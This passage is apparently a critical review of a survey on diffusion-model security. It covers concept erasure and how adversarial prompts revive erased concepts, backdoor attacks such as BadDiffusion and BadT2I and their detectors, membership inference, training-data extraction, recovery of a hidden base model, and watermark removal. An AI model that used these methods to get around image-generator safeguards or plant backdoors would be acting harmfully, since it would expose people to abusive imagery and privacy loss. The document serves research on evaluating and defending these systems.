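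The first sum makes each concept to erase, $c_i$, act like a harmless substitute, $c_i^{*}$. The second keeps the concepts in $P$ as they were, and the last term discourages large changes. Every term is a squared error, so linear algebra gives the exact answer in one step. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) compares methods for erasing one concept after another, using one update per request for UCE and 200 training steps for ESD.

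ESD changes what the model predicts when it receives the concept. UCE instead edits how the model processes the concept's name, which makes it fast, but the model may still generate the concept if someone finds another encoding that produces it. RECE, a later closed-form method, repeatedly searches for such encodings and erases them too.

Pruning relies on the observation that some neurons specialize in particular concepts, which *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) attributes to ConceptPrune. ConceptPrune compares how strongly each neuron responds to prompts with and without an unwanted concept, then disables the neurons most specialized for it. It should work less well for a concept that shares most of its neurons with harmless concepts.

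Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steers image generation away from a list of unsafe concepts without changing the model's weights. It does this by computing an extra prediction for those concepts at each denoising step. An operator can change the list at any time, but anyone who has the code can remove the steering.

SLD also seems to reduce image quality more than ESD-u does. The usual measure, FID, compares generated pictures with real ones, and lower scores are better. On ordinary captions, Gandikota and colleagues report FID scores of 14.50 for Stable Diffusion, 13.68 for ESD-u, and 16.90 and 18.76 for the medium and strongest settings of SLD. ESD-u probably scored better than Stable Diffusion because the real pictures contain no nudity. With $\eta = 3$ it scored 17.27, so strong erasure removes this advantage. A hosted service, whose users have no access to the code, might still prefer SLD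 because it is easy to adjust.

### How erased concepts come back

Users can get around ESD, contrary to Gandikota and colleagues' claim that they could not do so even with access to the weights. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) measured how often models reproduce an erased concept, first with normal prompts and then with adversarial ones.

| Model | Normal prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, nothing erased | 96.1% | 95.0% |
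| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% |

Receler held up because its developers trained it against attacks. Their training method alternates between searching for encodings that revive the concept and training a small add-on network to suppress them. An attacker who tuned prompts specifically for Receler might succeed more often than the attacks reported here, as happened with the purifier DiffPure.

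AdvUnlearn combines ESD with the same kind of adversarial training. Its developers tried several parts of the model and found that erasing concepts in the text encoder resisted attacks best, according to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025). This makes sense because prompt attacks have to pass through the encoder. But someone who downloads the model could presumably put the original CLIP encoder back, so AdvUnlearn suits hosted services better than released weights.

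Robust erasure tends to damage other content. AdvUnlearn includes a penalty for changing a set of concepts it should keep, but *AEGIS* (2026) still identifies loss of image quality as a main weakness of robust methods. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), accuracy on unrelated concepts was about 52 percent for STEREO, a robust method, and 81.1 percent for HiRM-S, the paper's own method. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that RECE was slightly more robust than the paper's own method but worse for general concepts. The computation required is another problem, since *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that searches with few samples miss much of the concept. New methods usually do well in the papers that introduce them,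 so these comparisons need independent checks.

The HiRM-S paper also tested whether the models had lost the concept. In one test, an unedited model starts a picture and the erased model finishes it. UCE still produced a recognizable version of the concept 42.7 percent of the time and the ESD variants 21 to 37 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for HiRM-S. This test is a poor measure of danger, because an attacker who has the unedited model has no reason to use the erased one. It is better evidence that much of the erased knowledge is still in the model, and *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) cites similar probes for the same conclusion. Erasing a concept also protects little if the original weights are already public, as they are for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

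Tests have become broader. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) tries direct requests, three kinds of adversarial attack, paraphrases and closely related concepts. But its baseline is still Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity from noise toward an image rather than the noise itself. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) found the original ESD incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 for this reason. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of ESD that uses velocities, but the older robustness figures may not apply to it.

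### What a success rate leaves out

Ma and colleagues point out that no detector of successful jailbreaks is perfect. For example, the nudity detector in the ESD tests gave so many false alarms for one body part that Gandikota and colleagues had to check those images by hand.

How large a result looks also depends on the denominator and the starting point. The 134 flagged pictures are 17 percent of the original model's 796 but only 3 percent of all the prompts. ESD cut the classifier's accuracy on cassette players to 0.6 percent, from only 15.6 percent with the original Stable Diffusion.

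Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 15 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is $1 - 0.85^{10}$, or about 80 percent. Real attempts are not fully independent, but a low success rate per attempt can still mean weak protection against someone who keeps trying. Success rates also give the same weight to a nude picture of an invented adult as to a fake nude of a real person, though the second is much worse.

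### Backdoors

Ma and colleagues divide backdoor attacks on diffusion models into training manipulation, in which the attacker trains and releases the model, and data poisoning, in which the attacker only adds bad examples to the training set.

BadDiffusion belongs to the first group. A normal diffusion model starts from random noise with an average of zero. BadDiffusion trains the model to turn noise shifted by a trigger image $r$ into a picture the attacker has chosen, while still producing normal pictures from unshifted noise.

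The survey's text calls BadDiffusion the first backdoor attack on text-to-image models, but its table lists the target as DDPM, an early diffusion model that takes no prompt. The table is right. The text also says that attacks in this group typically target models without prompts, and it credits VillanDiffusion with the extension to prompts. The error matters because most users of text-to-image generators type a prompt and let the software pick the noise, so a trigger hidden in the noise can't affect them unless the attacker also controls the noise.

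BadT2I, in the second group, targets text-to-image models. The attacker pairs captions containing a trigger with altered images. Depending on the version of the attack, the trigger later makes the model add a patch to the image, replace an object or change the style. BAGM uses ordinary words as triggers, so users set off the backdoor without knowing it. For example, a request for "drinks" produces images of a particular brand.

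Despite their names, the training manipulation and data poisoning groups divide attacks more cleanly by trigger type than by the access an attacker needs. All five attacks under training manipulation use visual triggers, and all seven under data poisoning use textual ones. But one of those seven, RA, retrains the text encoder with an extra loss term that keeps it working normally, which requires more access than adding bad examples to someone else's dataset. A company worried about images scraped from the web therefore cannot treat the data poisoning group as a list of its risks.

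T2IShield detects textual triggers by examining cross-attention maps, which show where each word affects the picture. These maps normally differ from word to word, but a trigger overrides the other words and makes their maps look alike. Ufid slightly changes the input and checks whether the picture changes too, since a picture produced by a backdoor tends to stay the same. Both methods should work best when the trigger takes over the whole image. If it only swaps one object or brand, most of the picture still follows the prompt, so the signs of a backdoor are probably fainter.

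Elijah removes backdoors like BadDiffusion's. It searches for the shift in the noise that triggers the backdoor, then retrains the model to treat shifted noise like ordinary noise. The survey's table lists five removal methods. Most target less widely used models, and only NaviDet is listed as targeting Stable Diffusion, although T2IShield also includes a way to weaken the backdoors it finds.

### Unlimited changes and limited language

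Attacks on image classifiers can usually change each pixel only slightly, while a jailbreaker can rewrite the entire prompt. That freedom may be why jailbreaks are harder to stop. It does weaken prompt filters, which can't anticipate every wording. It helps much less against a filter that checks the finished image, because the image has to show the forbidden content however the prompt is worded. Receler's results also suggest that training can block many rewordings at once. Deciding which images to forbid may be the harder problem, since a nude can be pornography, a painting or a medical illustration.

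Another explanation from Ma and colleagues is that diffusion models often lack language understanding because developers optimize them mainly to produce pixels, so the models may misread a prompt and generate harmful content. This fits generators that rely on CLIP, as the nonsense word for birds shows, but it fits newer systems less well. In 2025, Alibaba released Qwen-Image, a diffusion model that reads prompts with a vision-language model, and OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, a large language model.

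Interpreting prompts more accurately would help a generator detect disguised requests, but it would also help the generator produce the requested images. It would not stop PGJ, which replaces a forbidden item in the prompt with a harmless one that looks the same. The generator already interprets that prompt correctly, so only a check of the image could catch the result.

Ma and colleagues warn that adding language skills may create new weaknesses. One has already appeared. Generators that can write legible words in an image can also write offensive ones. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* tested ESD against offensive text on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that strong fine-tuning also damaged harmless text.

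## Extracting data and models, and protecting ownership

Some attackers want to extract information from a diffusion model rather than make it misbehave: whether a certain picture was in its training data, the training pictures themselves, or weights that the developer never released. The survey covers these attacks and methods for protecting the owners of pictures and models.

### Testing for a training picture

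The simplest membership test classifies an image as training data if the model's noise-prediction loss on it falls below a threshold. A single run is unreliable because the loss depends on the random noise the attacker adds.

SecMI avoids most of that randomness. It moves the picture to a chosen noise level along a path determined by the model's predictions, then takes one more step toward noise and one step back. The score is the distance between the picture before and after these two steps. According to *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), another survey, SecMI assumes that this kind of error is lower for training pictures.

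Ma and colleagues class SecMI as a likelihood attack, which estimates how probable a picture is under the model. Their table also includes reconstruction-error attacks, which have the model regenerate a picture and measure how close the result is to the original. Structural similarity attacks compare the layout of the two pictures rather than individual pixels. Gradient attacks examine how training on the picture would change the weights. The remaining group uses an auxiliary dataset of extra pictures to learn to tell members from nonmembers.

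Even a test that works can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 candidate pictures were in the training data, and a test correctly flags 10 percent of those 1,000 but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 100 pictures that were in the training data and 990 that were not. Only about 9 percent of the flagged pictures were in the training data, so a photographer could not rely on any single match.

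### What fairer test sets show

An early study, *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023), reported an attack that identified 100 percent of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, although the attack became harder as the training set grew.

Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, identified two flaws in how researchers had tested attacks on Stable Diffusion. Some researchers fine-tuned the model on a small set of pictures, which it then overfitted. Others took their nonmembers (pictures the model had not trained on) from a different collection than the training pictures, so an attack could succeed just by recognizing the collection.

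Dubiński and colleagues built LAION-mi, a fairer test set for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. The members come from the model's training data, and the nonmembers come from a related collection with captions machine-translated into English. The researchers discarded about 75 percent of the candidate nonmembers because they might duplicate training pictures. A simple classifier could still tell the two groups' captions apart with 90 percent accuracy, so the researchers filtered the members until the classifier did little better than chance.

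The table shows the share of members that three of their attacks identified at a 1 percent false-positive rate. Random guessing would identify 1 percent.

| Attack | Model fine-tuned on 633 Pokémon pictures | Original model, LAION-mi |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loss threshold | 80.9% | 1.92% |
| Best attack on LAION-mi, which changes how noise is added | 97.3% | 2.51% |
| Comparing the picture with one generated from its caption | 12.0% | 0.35% |

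Only the last attack would work on a commercial service that returns nothing but images, and it did worse than guessing on LAION-mi. In the example above, the best attack would find 25 members and raise the same 990 false alarms.

Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, found the same weakness in SecMI. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, SecMI caught 28.9 percent of members when the nonmembers came from a different dataset, but only 1.3 percent when they came from a matching one. They then trained a classifier without access to the diffusion model. On new pictures from the mismatched datasets, it caught 90 percent of members with 12 percent false positives. An attack can therefore do well on a test with mismatched datasets without detecting membership.

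GSA, a gradient attack, could still partly distinguish members from nonmembers on the matched data. It correctly flagged 70 percent of members but also flagged 27 percent of nonmembers. Applied to the 100,000 candidates, it would flag more than 27,000 pictures, of which about 2.6 percent would be members, hardly better than the best attack on LAION-mi.

The survey's table lists the work by Dubiński and colleagues as another loss-based attack, DuMI, but doesn't mention their main finding, that such attacks perform poorly.

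The testing problem persists. *FiMMIA* (2025) checked recent membership benchmarks for text and images and found severe mismatches between members and nonmembers in most of them, though LAION-mi was mostly unaffected. *Noise as a Probe* (2026) still tests its attack on Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on small datasets, including one of 416 Pokémon pictures.

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, agree that the older signals weaken on pre-training data. They attribute this to the image encoder, which discards fine detail, and the random noise, which hides most of what is left. Their attack, SD-MIA, changes the caption instead of the picture. A language model rewrites the caption in many ways, the generator produces an image from each version, and the attacker measures how closely the best results match the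 original picture. If the picture was in the training data, slightly altered captions should still produce a similar one.

Qi and colleagues report that SD-MIA beats earlier attacks on LAION-mi, including some that use the model's internals. Those attacks barely beat guessing, so outperforming them doesn't make SD-MIA reliable enough to prove that a company trained on a particular picture. They also tested closed commercial generators, but those results are hard to check because the training sets are secret.

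Simple attacks worked very well in Dubiński's Pokémon test, and that result still matters for people who fine-tune models. A clinic that fine-tunes a generator on a few hundred scans and then shares it faces much the same risk. One defense is differentially private training, which limits each picture's influence on the model's updates and adds noise to them. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* found that this weakened the attacks but severely damaged the model's output.

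### Recovering the pictures themselves

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues recovered training pictures from Stable Diffusion by prompting it with their captions. They used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in the training data and generated 500 images from each, 175 million in total. Images from one caption normally vary, so if many were nearly identical, the model had probably memorized a picture, and the researchers compared the result with the training data. They recovered 94 pictures by their strict measure of similarity.

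That is about 0.03 percent of the captions they tried, and those captions were chosen because their pictures were the most likely to be memorized. Extraction is therefore unlikely for most pictures in a large training set, but it still matters to someone whose private photograph is among the exceptions. The results also suggest removing duplicates before training as a partial remedy. Dubiński and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30 percent of the images in the main English part of LAION were duplicates.

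Some diffusion models take no prompt, so the attacker has no caption to try. SIDE makes a substitute. It sorts pictures into groups, trains a classifier to recognize the groups in noisy images, and uses the classifier to steer the model toward one group $y$ at a time:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + \lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y \mid x_t)$$

The first term is the model's usual direction for removing noise. The second points toward images that the classifier would put in group $y$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. If a group is narrow enough, the model may reproduce an image it has memorized.

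SIDE needs access to the model's internals, and the survey lists tests of it only on standard datasets such as CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Liang and You point out that researchers often train small diffusion models for hundreds of passes over the same pictures, whereas large ones may be trained on each picture once or twice. Success on small models is therefore weak evidence that the attack would work on a generator trained on billions of images.

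Ma and colleagues ask what makes a model switch from generating to copying, and how to measure memorization. A measure that counts only exact matches would miss a recognizable face with a different background, but one that counts every picture with a similar encoding would include ordinary images of the same subject.

### Recovering a base model from its descendants

The survey's later text still calls Spectral DeTuning the only known model extraction attack on diffusion models. It applies when a developer keeps a base model private but releases several versions fine-tuned with LoRA. In each layer, the weights of version $i$ are

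$$W_i = W + M_i, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(M_i) \le r$$

where $W$ is the hidden base and $M_i$ the change from fine-tuning. A low-rank change is simple in the sense that it takes few numbers to describe. If $W$ is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, it has a million entries, but a rank-16 change is the product of two matrices with 32,000 entries between them.

The attacker starts by averaging the released versions to get a first guess at $W$, then alternates between two updates:

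$$M_i \leftarrow \operatorname{SVD}_r(W_i - W), \qquad W \leftarrow \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(W_i - M_i)$$

$\operatorname{SVD}_r$ is a truncated singular value decomposition, which gives the closest matrix of rank $r$. The first update uses the current guess at the base to estimate what fine-tuning added to each version. The second update subtracts those estimates from the versions and averages the results. Each round brings the guess closer to a base that all the versions could share.

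An attacker with only one released version cannot separate the base from the change. Two versions are not enough either, because there are infinitely many ways to split the difference between them into two low-rank changes. More versions rule out most of the wrong answers. Full fine-tuning should also defeat the method, because the changes would no longer be low-rank.

A developer might keep a base model private because it lacks the safety training of the released versions, and Spectral DeTuning could undo that precaution. The attacker already has several complete sets of weights, so the method doesn't show whether someone can copy a generator through its public interface, which is what many people would understand by model extraction.

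### Protective noise and watermarks

Ma and colleagues divide ownership protection into methods for natural data, generated data and models. Anti-DreamBooth, a method for natural data, protects photographs of people against DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a generator on a few photographs of someone so that it can draw that person in new scenes. Anti-DreamBooth adds faint noise to photographs before their owner posts them. To find the noise, it alternates between fine-tuning a substitute model on the photographs and adjusting the noise to raise that model's loss. UnSeg's protective noise lowers the loss instead.

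Anti-DreamBooth has held up poorly. Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested it and two similar tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) and found that easy steps, such as adding noise and then enlarging the picture with an upscaling model, greatly weakened the protection.

Stable Signature marks generated images by fine-tuning the decoder, the last part of Stable Diffusion, so that every image contains a hidden string of bits that a separate program can read. A statistical test then checks whether the bits read from an image could match that string by chance. With a 48-bit string, for example, an unmarked image would match about 24 bits by chance, and the probability of matching at least 40 is less than 2 in a million.

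The mark survives only while users keep the altered decoder. As proof that Stable Signature is fragile, Safety at Scale cites an attack that removes the mark by fine-tuning the decoder on unmarked images. If an unmarked version of the decoder is public, a user could swap it in. Other attacks slightly change each finished image, rather than the model, until the program can no longer read the mark.

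Tree-Ring is the survey's example of a watermark that identifies a model. It writes a pattern of rings into the Fourier transform of the random noise that the model turns into an image. To check an image, the owner runs the denoising process backward to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings. The method requires no retraining, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can start from ordinary noise and leave the rings out.

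The survey files Stable Signature under generated data and Tree-Ring under models, on the grounds that model attribution uses a mark for the whole model. This seems backward, because Stable Signature changes the model's weights and puts the same string in every image, while Tree-Ring leaves the weights unchanged. In *Membership is Ownership*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) instead sort watermarks by where the signal is, because that largely determines how hard it is to remove. They place Stable Signature among the marks tied to the model, which they say survive a change of starting noise but somewhat reduce the model's quality and can be weakened by removal attacks.

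SleeperMark, a 2025 method in the survey, tries to make a model's watermark survive fine-tuning by keeping it separate from what the model learns about the content of images. This addresses a thief who fine-tunes a stolen model, but someone might still find and remove the watermark.

### The same techniques on both sides

Protecting ownership doesn't address the privacy attacks that the survey covers before it. A watermark can help a photographer show that a company copied her work, but it doesn't protect a patient whose scan was in a training set, because the patient is harmed when someone learns about the scan, even if nobody copies it.

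Membership inference can be used to invade privacy or to protect ownership, as Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge. An insurer could use it to find out that someone's scan was in a collection from cancer patients, and an artist could use it to check whether a model was trained on their work without permission. Backdoors can also protect ownership. In one watermarking scheme in the survey, the owner trains a generator to produce a QR code whenever the prompt contains a secret marker, so that they can prove a stolen copy is theirs.

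Jiang and colleagues use membership inference to detect stolen models. The owner keeps part of the training data secret and later tests whether a suspect model has memorized it. For each secret picture, the method adds noise at 50 random levels, measures how well the model reconstructs the picture, and compares a typical low error with a threshold. It then counts the pictures that pass. The owner must also show that the suspect model differs from public models that never trained on the secret pictures.

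A test that gives weak evidence on one picture can give strong evidence when its results are counted over many. Suppose a test flags 2.5 percent of members and 1 percent of nonmembers, about as weak as the best attack on LAION-mi. With 5,000 secret pictures, the test should flag about 50, give or take 7, for a model that wasn't stolen, and about 125 for one that was. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap, provided the false-positive rate really is 1 percent for these pictures.

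Jiang and colleagues report that their method stays stable when a thief fine-tunes the model or perturbs its weights, and it doesn't reduce image quality because the owner doesn't alter the model. But whoever runs the test needs the suspect model's weights, which a thief is unlikely to hand over without a court order. The owner must also keep the secret pictures private, since a rival who independently trained on them could be mistaken for a thief.

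### Who used the data, and who should be paid

Version 4 of the survey ends its discussion of data practices with three questions, which the later text drops. Data owners should be able to find out who used their data, viewers should be able to find out who generated an image, and people whose pictures shaped the image should be able to claim a share of any profit.

Ma and colleagues propose using membership inference to find out who used the data. The tests above are too weak for a single picture in a large training set, but someone who owns thousands of pictures could combine the results, as Jiang and colleagues do for models. Liang and You argue that even then, a copyright claim requires generated images substantially similar to the owner's work, which a yes-or-no membership test can't provide. An extracted picture could provide that evidence, but only if the model memorized it.

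Watermarks can help show who generated an image, if the service adds them and nobody removes them. A missing watermark proves little, because open models let users leave it out. Ma and colleagues also want the mark to identify the user, perhaps by username. That would help trace a fake nude to whoever made it, but it could also expose someone who anonymously made a cartoon of a politician.

The hardest question is which training pictures shaped a generated image. ProMark watermarks training pictures so that the watermarks reappear when the model generates a similar concept. This could work for an archive that marks its pictures before licensing them to a developer. It can't divide credit among the billions of unmarked pictures that developers have already used, and most of those probably affect any one image too little to justify a measurable payment.
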